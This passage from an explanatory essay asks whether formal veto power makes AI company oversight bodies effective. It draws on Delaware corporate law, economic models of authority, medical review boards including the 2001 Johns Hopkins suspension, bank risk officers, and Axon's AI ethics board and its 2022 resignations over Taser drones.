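# Does formal veto power make AI oversight bodies effective?

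## What a veto is and what can make it hold

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up oversight bodies, such as boards, committees, councils and trusts, to check their executives on safety or ethics. Some are advisory boards, whose recommendations the company can reject. Others hold a veto, a formal right to stop a specific decision such as the release of a model, or can replace the people in charge.

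Bodies with legal power over executives have not always constrained them more than bodies without it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its advisory board's 2019 recommendation to keep face recognition off the cameras. OpenAI's board of directors had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but took him back within a week. Separating the legal right from whatever makes people respect it makes cases like these easier to understand.

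### Four kinds of binding authority

A veto is one form of binding authority, which is any power that others have a legal or contractual duty to respect. Other forms include the power to dismiss an executive, choose directors, or issue rulings that a company has agreed by contract to follow. The table covers companies incorporated in Delaware, the state whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's charter is its founding document, and its bylaws are internal rules that rank below the charter.

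| Power | Where it comes from | Who can enforce it | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one decision | The charter, a contract, or a delegation by the board of directors | Shareholders or directors in court (charter); the other party (contract); the board of directors (delegation) | Directors and shareholders together (charter); the parties (contract); the board of directors alone (delegation) |
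| Dismissing an executive | The bylaws and the board's general power to manage | The board of directors, with a court to settle who holds office | Whoever can change the bylaws or replace the directors |
| Choosing directors | Voting shares, or a right in the charter | The holder of the shares or the right, in court | Whoever can amend the charter |
| Issuing rulings under a contract | An agreement between the company and a separate body | The body, or another party to the agreement | Both parties, or the company alone once the agreement runs out |

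Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its directors unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If the directors create a safety committee by resolution, they can therefore take back its power. The economics paper *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) treats this as true of organisations generally. A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top, and any authority lower down rests on a promise that the boss keeps because doing so is in the boss's interest. On that view, an internal committee has a veto for as long as the directors find it worth honouring.

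A contract is harder to take back, although Delaware's courts and legislature have disagreed about how much a company can sign away. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed to get its founder's approval before taking various actions. In February 2024 a trial court struck down those approval rights because they were in a contract rather than the charter. Within months the legislature passed section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which lets a company promise a shareholder that it will not act without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the trial court because the challenge came nine years after the agreement, past the three-year limit. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the justices left open whether the approval rights had been valid.

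Under such a contract, the body whose consent is required may not be the party that can sue. For example, a company could promise an investor that it will not release any model without a safety committee's approval. The investor would then hold the right to sue, and if it preferred to see the model released, no one would enforce the veto. An outside body that owns no shares would need its own agreement with the company, made under the company's general power to contract. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) confirms that such an agreement can contain the same sort of consent clause.

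According to the synopsis, contracts under section 122(18) can impose remedies only on the corporation, not on its directors personally. Directors also keep their fiduciary duties, the legal duties they owe to the company and its shareholders, when they decide whether to perform or break a contract. A board could therefore conclude that its duty is to break a contractual veto, and only the company would be liable.

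Directors ordinarily hold the power to dismiss a chief executive. Shareholders at one company wrote a bylaw that let them remove officers directly, but the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held it invalid, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger recounts in *Gorman v. Salamone*. Shareholders who want an executive gone have to go through the directors. They can do so because shareholders can remove a director, while fellow directors cannot, a long-established rule that the Court of Chancery reiterated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. The power to choose directors thus ranks above the power to dismiss executives, but it works slowly, and its holder has to accept what the chosen directors decide about any particular release.

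### What an ethics board can do with a contract and without one

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examine what a company would have to do to give such a board force. Much of their answer depends on whether the board is external (a separate legal entity with a contract) or internal (a group of the company's employees).

A contract can make an external board's decisions binding on the company and attach penalties to disobedience. It can also include an override clause, such as one that lets the board of directors overrule the ethics board by the same voting majority. If the company disobeys a binding ruling, it can be liable under the contract, and courts can sometimes order specific performance, which requires the company to do what it promised. Schuett and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limits of a binding ruling when they stress that it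 cannot force the company to comply and that liability is the worst legal consequence. According to the Delaware synopsis, specific performance is a possible remedy, though not where the promised action requires a shareholder vote that has not taken place. But a company can release a model in an afternoon, which may be too fast for a court to stop it.

The only ethics board with binding powers that researchers identified in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts with the board's members. A company that pays its overseers directly can pressure them, or even shut the body down, by withholding money without changing its formal powers. Meta reduced that risk by funding the trust several years ahead.

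An internal board has no such protection. Senior management or the directors can disband it when they like, and its members risk their careers if they argue against a profitable product. But its members know the company and can ask colleagues for information informally. An external board has more legal force but tends to know less, because it sees only public material and whatever the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, send them late, or hide the important part in a long document, and that it may do some of this unintentionally.

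Boards also have informal leverage, the ability to change a decision without any right to make it. A board can publish its view and provoke an outcry, or its members can resign. Employees can leave or threaten to, which hurts most at a company that struggles to hire, and shareholders can campaign. This leverage works through constituencies, the groups whose support or opposition limits what executives can do. Schuett and colleagues still expect boards with binding powers to be more effective, and they expect many companies to refuse to create one for that reason. These are reasonable guesses, but they had almost no evidence to test them against because only one binding board existed.

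### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have a standard way to describe the gap between a body's powers on paper and its influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, the gap between the two arises from information.

The model has a principal, such as a board of directors, who holds the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as management, who proposes one. Each may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. Let E be the chance that the principal learns this. If she does, she chooses the project she prefers and can ignore the agent. If she does not, she does best to approve whatever an informed agent suggests, because a blind choice would probably turn out worse and the agent's favourite usually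 has some value for her too. If a safety board can form its own view of only one release in five, management has real authority over the other four, however the charter is worded.

The principal investigates harder, which raises E, when more is at stake and when she trusts the agent less. Having too many matters to supervise lowers E, and so does urgency, because she checks less thoroughly when a product will be worth selling only for a short time. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An oversight body that first hears of a model a week before launch is in the same position.

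A veto can also worsen the information an oversight body receives. When their interests differ enough, an agent has a reason to withhold information from a principal he expects to overrule him, but not if his own decision is final. Executives might therefore tell an advisory board things they would keep from a body with a veto. Aghion and Tirole give a partial answer in a footnote. If some projects would seriously harm the principal, and the agent can prove which ones would not, she can refuse them all until he provides that proof. Demanding evidence in this way is probably the best use a safety body could make of a veto. It requires evidence that the body can check for itself, and members who are willing to reject a model without knowing that it is dangerous.

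### When executives obey

A well-informed body still needs executives to comply, and they may weigh what defiance would cost. As a rough rule, they proceed against the body's wishes if

G > p × C

where G is their gain from going ahead, p is the chance that somebody detects the defiance and punishes it, and C is the cost of the punishment to them.

Suppose G is 100, using invented numbers in arbitrary units. Defying a veto carries a heavy penalty, C = 500, but the only party able to sue is reluctant to, so p = 0.1. The expected cost is 50, which is less than G, and the executives go ahead. Ignoring an advisory board carries no legal penalty, but public resignations by its members and anger among staff are likely, so p = 0.8 and C = 200. The expected cost is 160, which is more than G, and the executives hold back.

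With these penalties, the veto would work once p exceeded 0.2, while the advisory board needs p above 0.5. A veto can therefore work with much weaker enforcement, provided the penalty is large and falls on the people who make the decision. If the company pays the damages and its executives hardly feel them, C may be small. The legal penalty and the public row can also be combined. If they are separate costs, a body with both behind it imposes an expected cost of 210, enough to stop a decision worth 180 to the executives that neither would stop alone.

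The second condition is that the body can withstand the losses that using its power would bring, since executives who know that it cannot will treat p as close to zero. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar case, in which the agent may start a project without permission and the principal can reverse it later, but only at some loss to herself. She steps in only when the project would harm her more than the reversal would. For an oversight body, the loss might be its funding, half the staff, much of the company's value, or its members' own positions. Executives can increase the loss by announcing a launch date or signing customers before the review is over. A right to refuse approval in advance is therefore more useful than a right to recall a product already on sale, even if the two look alike in a charter.

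### The case for vetoes, and a model that assumes obedience

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics processes without a veto hardly constrain anyone involved in the military use of AI research. Universities and laboratories produce impact assessments and codes of conduct, they say, but nobody has the authority to stop a harmful transfer. Responsibility is spread across researchers, funders and licensing offices, so each can blame another. An institution that turns down military money bears the loss alone, and a less scrupulous competitor takes the contract. Paperwork can also replace a decision, because people who have documented a concern feel that they have dealt with it. Sahoo and colleagues want a veto that only predefined risks can trigger, with a collective vote, a right of appeal, and legal protection for those who use it. They add that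 without this protection, retaliation would make the veto unusable in practice.

Their point about competition is strong, but it supports a veto that binds a whole field. A veto inside one company does not bind its competitors, so the executives' G stays as high as before.

An appendix gives a toy model of the argument. Let n be the number of actors in a chain of decisions and α the chance that each further actor coordinates with the rest. Each actor carries 1/n of the responsibility, all of them coordinate with probability α^(n−1), and the enforceable share of responsibility is the product, α^(n−1)/n. With the default values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, this is 0.774 / 6, or about 0.13. Most of the drop comes from dividing by six, since even perfect coordination would give only 0.17.

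With a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set the figure to 1 by assumption. They also set restraint by assumption. Without a veto, institutions choose how far to hold back on a scale from 0 to 1, and the default values lead to an equilibrium of 0.15. With a veto, restraint equals whatever level the veto prescribes. Under both assumptions, if ethics documentation is at its maximum and the veto prescribes full restraint, harm in the model falls from about 98 out of 100 to zero. Nearly all of that fall comes from assuming that people obey the veto, which is what its critics doubt.

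One repair would be to replace the 1 with q, the chance that executives comply. In the illustration above, where defying the veto brought a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, q is zero and the veto does worse than having none. But on the terms of Sahoo and colleagues' model, any q above 0.13 favours the veto, so even a veto that executives respected only one time in seven would do better than none. The model contains no data on whether real vetoes meet that threshold.

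The historical precedents that Sahoo and colleagues describe are more informative. In each, one body can say no, but the punishment depends on power from elsewhere, often a government's. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can decline to certify that a state complies, but it cannot impose sanctions and has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. Medical research committees can block a study because institutions that ignore the rules risk their federal funding. American export licensing rests on fines of up to $300,000 per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the consequences must be material and automatic. They also note that North Korea withdrew from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003, which no veto could have prevented, and they judge the consequences of withdrawal to be limited.

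### Reading an unused veto

If a committee has held a veto for three years and never used it, that record alone doesn't show whether the veto works. The veto may deter executives, so that they drop or repair risky plans before the committee sees them. Or executives may ignore it because they know that the committee learns too little or would never dare to use it. Aghion and Tirole raise this difficulty when they discuss how to measure real authority: anyone who counts how often a superior overrules her subordinates has to correct for the proposals they never made because they expected her to refuse.

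They also describe how a superior with many subordinates may let minor matters pass on purpose, to build a reputation for stepping in only on important ones. From outside, this looks just like rubber-stamping, but the superior knows what she is approving.

Telling these apart requires looking at what happened before the vote. Deterrence is more likely if executives delayed a release, added safeguards or withdrew a plan after the committee asked questions, and more likely still if they behaved differently on matters outside its remit. Late documents and unanswered requests would be evidence against it. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out who gets lobbied in an organisation, since people rarely lobby someone whose approval is automatic.

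A committee's use of its veto is also ambiguous evidence of its power. Executives who fully believed in the veto would probably not have submitted the proposal, unless they misjudged what the committee would accept. But if the refusal stands, it shows that the committee could withstand the consequences of refusing at least once.

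## Earlier vetoes: medical research committees and bank risk officers

Committees that review medical research in the United States have held a legal veto over it since the 1970s, and many large banks have had a chief risk officer since the 1990s. The research committees' veto is as strong as the law can make it. Bank risk officers tend to have less formal power, which depends on their rank, pay and access to the board of directors and may or may not let them stop a trade.

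### A refusal that officials cannot reverse

The U.S. *National Research Act* (1974) made the committees a condition of federal research money. An organisation applying for a federal health grant to study human subjects must assure the government that it has set up an institutional review board, a requirement now in the U.S. Code's *Institutional Review Boards; Ethics Guidance Program*. The board checks that the risks to participants are as small as sound research design allows, that the likely benefits justify them, and that participants give informed consent. At least one member whose main concerns lie outside science must attend its meetings.

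Two sentences of federal regulation, 45 CFR 46.112 (*Review by Institution*), establish the veto. A university's officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. A dean who wants an unapproved study to go ahead therefore has to persuade the board or change the study. *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1* limits the government in the same way. The health secretary may not fund an application that needs such a review unless a majority of the board's members recommended it. The Food and Drug Administration also bars overriding a board in the research it regulates, under a rule that was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Review by institution*.

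The federal Office for Human Research Protections enforces the rules. Each institution gives the government a written promise to comply, called an assurance, and cannot carry out federally supported research on people without one. The office can halt all of that research by suspending the assurance, including studies whose leaders did nothing wrong. This gives a university's researchers a reason to care whether their colleagues comply with the board's decisions.

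### Johns Hopkins, 2001

In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma experiment at Johns Hopkins University. A review board at the university's Bayview Medical Center had approved the study. In mid-July, federal inspectors spent three days at Hopkins interviewing board members and going through the files of more than 60 studies.

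The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) set out its findings in a letter dated 19 July. Before the board approved the study, neither it nor the researchers had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have produced. The board didn't know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, and it approved a consent form that called the chemical a "medication". During the experiment, the researchers changed the solution and the inhalation equipment without the board's approval. Their first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers did not report this promptly, and they exposed a second volunteer before the symptoms had cleared, and then a third, Roche.

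The boards at Hopkins never discussed most new proposals individually at a meeting, even though the rules required it. The School of Medicine's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. Some members helped review projects in which they had a conflict of interest, and boards sent out approval letters before checking that researchers had made the requested changes. The office had already raised several of these issues in an October 2000 letter.

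The suspension immediately barred Hopkins from enrolling new participants in federally supported research, and existing participants could continue only where that was in their own interest. It affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Hopkins had received $301 million in federal research money the year before, more than any other medical school, CBS News reported in *Human Research Suspended at Johns Hopkins University*. The university called the decision "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous" in a statement quoted in News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*. Its medical dean, Edward Miller, told PBS in *Research Halt* that he had contacted the health secretary directly and received a reply. On 23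 July, four days after the suspension began, the office approved a plan to correct the deficiencies and let research resume, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001).

A warning letter had failed to fix the boards in nine months, but the loss of federal support produced a plan in those four days. Before it would lift the suspension, the office had demanded plans for additional boards, training, and proper meetings on every study that needed one. But patients depended on some of the suspended trials, and the dean could reach a member of the cabinet, so the government would probably have struggled to keep the suspension going for months.

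The board had full legal power to stop the study, and nobody had overruled it. It approved the study because it knew too little, an extreme case of formal authority without real authority. The inspectors praised the board members' commitment and reported that researchers respected the process, but they were worried about the workload. The School of Medicine had two boards, which between them had met 21 times since October. If half of the 2,400 studies fell to those boards and each needed a yearly review, they had to review about 45 at every meeting. Some would have qualified for a quicker procedure, but even half that number would have been too many to discuss each one seriously.

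### What approval and rejection rates can show

The most obvious measures of a review board are how many studies it rejects outright and how many it sends back for changes. As with any rarely used veto, a low rejection rate could reflect deterrence or inattention, but it could also mean that the board prefers to negotiate changes.

Requests for changes are better evidence, because somebody usually has to read a proposal to find fault with it. But a count of requests gives the same weight to lowering a dose as to rewording a form. It also doesn't show whether researchers complied, and at Hopkins the approval sometimes went out before anyone had checked. The Hopkins records were also too incomplete for a reliable count. Besides the missing minutes, the boards didn't record their decisions study by study, and they often left out why they wanted a change. In some files, a subcommittee had raised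 concerns, but the minutes didn't show that the full board ever dealt with them.

Neither rate measures how many injuries review prevented. Measuring that would require comparing reviewed research with similar unreviewed research, which is hard to find when the law requires review of nearly all research.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

A chief risk officer monitors a bank's total risk, including the risks taken by traders and executives whose bonuses depend on those risks. Banks entered the 2007–2008 crisis with risk officers of very different standing, so economists could examine whether that standing mattered.

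Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study that appeared in a journal the following year, examined 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about a bank into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
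- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so the title alone no longer distinguished one bank from another.

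Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the whole sample. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower, which would turn a 4.7% fall into one of about 4.1%. A comparison between different banks gave a smaller reduction, 5.4%. For the crisis, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's average score from 2005 and 2006. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk 10.6% lower in 2007 and 2008, and with a return on assets 89% higher relative to the average for those two years. They warn readers to be very cautious about the size of the crisis effects, since the comparison can't account for unobserved differences between banks.

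It is less clear what the risk officers had stopped. Banks with high scores appeared to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities central to the crisis, but that difference shrank and lost statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings. When they tested the risk officer's relative pay separately from the experience and activity of the board's risk committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's characteristics.

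In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the share returns of 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Whether the risk officer sat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. For 85 mostly larger banks, they also knew whom the risk officer reported to. After adjusting for other differences between banks, they found returns about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported directly to the board of directors, and about 28 points lower where the risk officer reported to the chief executive. These effects are large for a group whose average loss was 26%. But only seven banks had the first arrangement and six the second, so a few unusual banks could have produced either result.

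They found that having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in 2006 with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year, compared with an average of four, to be associated with better returns than having no committee.

### Whether the risk officers made the difference

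A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, so a simple comparison between banks could credit the officer with the effect of the bank's caution. But a bank that plans to take large risks may also appoint a powerful officer because it needs one, and the comparison would then understate the officer's effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of the first pattern. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a permanent culture of caution, but a bank can also change its appetite for risk and its risk officer together. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's later risk management score from the improvements that other banks of similar size made between 1998 and 2000,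 which shouldn't depend on that bank's own appetite for risk. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. The test is sensible but not decisive, because banks of similar size often share supervisors and markets too. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter in practice. Aebi and colleagues had no valid way to run such a test.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied, then compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.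 Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

These results are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since their study measured how senior and active the overseers were, while the Dodd-Frank study measured whether banks had them. A bank that waits for a law before appointing a risk officer will also probably ignore that officer. Still, the Dodd-Frank study is the best causal evidence here, and it counts heavily against the idea that creating the position is enough.

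The research also gives an example of box-ticking. The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but this growing attention to risk had nothing to do with the new committees and officers, according to Drexel LeBow's research summary, *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

Outside supervision may have done more than risk officers to limit bank risk. Congress relaxed several rules for large banks in 2018, and Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, found that the banks that benefited then took on more risk. The change loosened stress tests and other supervision along with the requirement for a risk officer, so it is unclear which part mattered.

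Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that risk officers encouraged the growth of new and untested financial derivatives. Pernell explained in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers stopped trying to minimise risk and began helping banks get as close as possible to the permitted limits, because a safety margin earned shareholders nothing. This is a form of capture, in which overseers adopt the aims of the people they oversee. Pernell and her colleagues also suspect "moral licensing", meaning that other managers felt freer to take risks because the bank had appointed somebody to worry about them.

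### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could easily copy the wording of 45 CFR 46.112 into its charter, so that executives could cancel a release the safety committee had approved but not approve one it had refused. The sanction behind the wording is much harder to reproduce, because a company's money comes from investors and customers, many of whom want the release and none of whom has to leave if executives bypass the committee. State officials' power to hold OpenAI to its safety commitments is a partial substitute. The federal rules also bind rival universities, whereas one company's veto does not bind its competitors. And a regulator that could shut down an AI company might find a shutdown as hard to sustain as the Hopkins suspension if hospitals and other customers depended on the company's models.

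Companies could do more to make use of the veto routine. Researchers submit studies to review boards all the time, so they expect demands for changes and can plan for them. Board members get practice at saying no and can do it without causing a crisis. A safety committee that votes on two or three major releases a year has none of these advantages, because every refusal would disrupt a launch and probably make the news. It could get more practice by also ruling on smaller matters, such as new permissions for AI agents or the use of an unreleased model inside the company. It would then need enough staff to read what it receives, or it would run into the same problem as the Hopkins boards. The estimates on bank committees that met too seldom also suggest that regular use matters, though they are weak evidence.

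The reporting line is the easiest feature to copy. A head of safety could report to the board of directors, and only the directors could dismiss that person. The case for this rests more on common sense than on Aebi and colleagues' evidence from thirteen banks. The arrangement also depends on directors wanting to hear warnings. Bank directors have a fairly direct interest in avoiding bad loans, since the bank bears the losses unless the government rescues it. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company, so its directors may have less reason to act on the same advice.

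Capture would also be harder to spot at an AI company. A bank usually finds out within a few years whether its loans were bad, and economists can compare share prices across dozens of banks. AI companies have no agreed measure of how close a release came to disaster. A safety team that gradually came to treat the company's risk thresholds as targets, as the risk officers did with their limits, could keep approving releases for a long time before anyone outside noticed.

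## 2018 to 2025: advisory boards at Axon and Google

Axon created its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018. The board had neither the federal money behind medical review boards nor the senior post that bank risk officers hold. Its members gave advice on AI products for police, and they wrote in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) that formally approving products was not their job. Axon was free to ignore them, but for more than six years it kept face recognition off its body cameras, as they had advised.

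### How Axon's board worked

By June 2019 Axon's board had eleven members, with backgrounds in AI, computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. Axon picked the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them. Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

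Axon offered each board member up to $15,000 a year, made up of $5,000 plus another $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings, and covered travel costs. Some members turned the fee down or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that drafted the agendas and helped to prepare the report. Barry Friedman, the centre's director, sat on the board and later chaired it. Axon could have stopped paying its overseers at any time.

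The full board met in April 2018, October 2018 and April 2019, usually for two days. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, attended regularly, as did the managers in charge of AI and information security. At first, Axon's presentations left members little time to talk among themselves, and members once learned about a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings and short videos in advance and scheduled meetings to fit its product development. Members sent its engineers detailed written questions and reported that Axon had always given them the information they asked for. Employees could take ethical concerns to a designated board member.

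This was good access for an outside body. It fits the prediction in Aghion and Tirole's model that people share more with an adviser than with someone who can overrule them, although Axon may simply have wanted the board to work. Axon also published operating principles, in which it promised to give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons when it was considering a new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks. It also promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

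The members had a right to publish, but they could discuss a technology only once Axon had made it public. They had to keep products in development confidential, permanently if Axon dropped them. In practice, Axon cleared whatever they asked to tell reporters. But the members thought they had the most influence before Axon had designed a product, and if they talked the company out of one at that stage, they might never be able to say so. The public record therefore probably understates what they achieved, though it's hard to know by how much.

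### The 2019 report on face matching

Axon was already developing software that finds and tracks faces in a video so that police could blur the faces before releasing footage. The board strongly supported this but was concerned about face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people to identify someone.

The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to ethically justify using it on body cameras. The often-quoted accuracy figure of 99% means little without knowing the distance, the lighting and whether the camera is moving. The board preferred to discuss false positives, where the software matches a stranger to someone on the list, and false negatives, where it misses someone who is on it.

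Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom the police want, and the software identifies nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The software would be right about 99.9% of the people it scans. But about ten of its 19 alerts would be mistaken, so an officer who acted on an alert would have the wrong person more than half the time.

Errors were also more common for people of colour than for white people, for women than for men, and for younger people than for older people. The board called deployment with those gaps "a complete non-starter", because American policing already treated groups unequally.

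Some of the board's objections would apply even to perfect software. The board considered three uses it expected to be less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. Members didn't know how often police had trouble identifying drivers. Asking for a driver's consent would be a weak safeguard, since people often don't feel free to refuse an officer. Most open warrants were for minor offences, so a list meant for violent criminals could grow to include people who had missed a court date. The board therefore refused to endorse any face recognition product that police could customise as they liked. It also wanted each community to decide through an open, democratic process whether its police should have the technology.

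The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products, whether for cameras or for Evidence.com, the company's online store of police evidence. Smith promised less, saying that Axon "will not be commercializing face matching products" on its body cameras "at this time" and citing both ethical concerns and technical limitations. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, Axon agreed to the recommendation. That is a generous reading, because Axon could keep researching face matching, and could in principle sell it for something other than body cameras, without breaking Smith's promise.

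The board's position was also provisional, but it set conditions. Face matching had to become far more accurate, and equally accurate across groups, before the board would reconsider whether police should ever have it on their cameras. Smith's phrase "at this time" left Axon to decide when to reconsider.

### Other reasons for Axon to hold back

Forty-two civil rights and civil liberties groups had made this demand before the board did. In a letter to the board's members on 26 April 2018, the month Axon created the board, they said Axon should never offer real-time face recognition on body cameras. They argued that it would discourage people from protesting and that a mistaken match could get an innocent person killed, and they thought no safeguard could reduce those risks enough. The board attached the letter to its report but didn't adopt the permanent ban.

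Lawmakers were also restricting face recognition. In May 2019, a month before the report, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using it. California's legislature was considering a bill to keep the technology off police body cameras. The bill became law that October, and the ban lasted three years. A company that launched a body camera with face recognition in 2019 would have been unable to sell it to police in the country's most populous state.

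Face matching also faced practical problems, such as a camera battery that could not power continuous face scanning for a whole shift. Axon told the board that its staff were following the research but not working on putting face matching into a product. Axon therefore had no product to cancel and no customers to disappoint. The executives' gain from going ahead, G in the earlier rule, was small in 2019, so even a weak body could have swayed the decision.

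In December 2025 Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, told the Associated Press that it could put face recognition on its cameras but had chosen not to use it to proactively identify people. Axon's board had no authority over Motorola, so other pressures may have been enough to hold a company back. But Axon's public example may have been one of those pressures, so the board may still have had an effect.

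The board's influence is easier to see in some smaller decisions. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media sites and to promote laws on licence plate readers. At the board's suggestion, Axon had also begun training its staff about implicit bias. The members had an interest in claiming successes, especially while explaining why they had worked with Axon for so long. But the social media tool is stronger evidence of the board's influence than face matching, because Axon had a tool to withdraw.

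The board probably affected how Axon made its decision on face matching more than what it decided. Without the board, Axon would probably still have held off on face matching, but it might not have announced that publicly. The announcement gave reporters and critics a statement to cite against the company if it changed course.

### The vote on Taser drones, 2022

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the deliberations that followed, which took more than a year. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police who face an armed person often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officers kept their distance. Police in the United States were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and every member of the board took the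 possible benefit seriously.

With Axon's agreement, the board considered only that use and designed a pilot programme for it. Drones could never fire autonomously, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon each time. Legislators would have to authorise a police force to use the drones, and Axon would disable them if the force misused them. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four to recommend against the pilot, even if Axon met every condition.

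The majority's main doubts were about the police. The country has some 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and Friedman said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that the majority couldn't trust such a varied group with the product, however well Axon designed it. Officers had already used ordinary Tasers on children and on people in handcuffs. Members also worried that operators looking at a screen would use force too readily. Research on Tasers did little to reassure them. One study found that overall use of force in Chicago rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns, although force declined after Axon changed its training materials.

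Before the board could explain its vote to Axon, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It would station them in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. The board had never looked at this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman said he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

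Axon later described drones in schools as an idea rather than a product. That is a poor defence, because Axon had promised in its operating principles to discuss a technology with the board while still considering it. But the board could not enforce that promise. Smith defended the announcement by saying the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

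Nine members announced their resignations on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before. They had even drawn up controls in case Axon went ahead with the pilot against their recommendation. But Axon skipped the consultation and announced a much broader use of the weapon. Mecole Jordan-McBride had voted for the pilot and also resigned, which suggests that the members did not leave because they had lost an argument.

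Accounts agree that the vote was 8–4 but differ on the board's size. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives thirteen members, while the former members' own report gives twelve. Twelve is probably right because it matches the votes cast, unless a thirteenth member did not vote. Nine people signed the resignation statement, but the Associated Press later counted only Friedman and seven others.

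### What the resignations achieved

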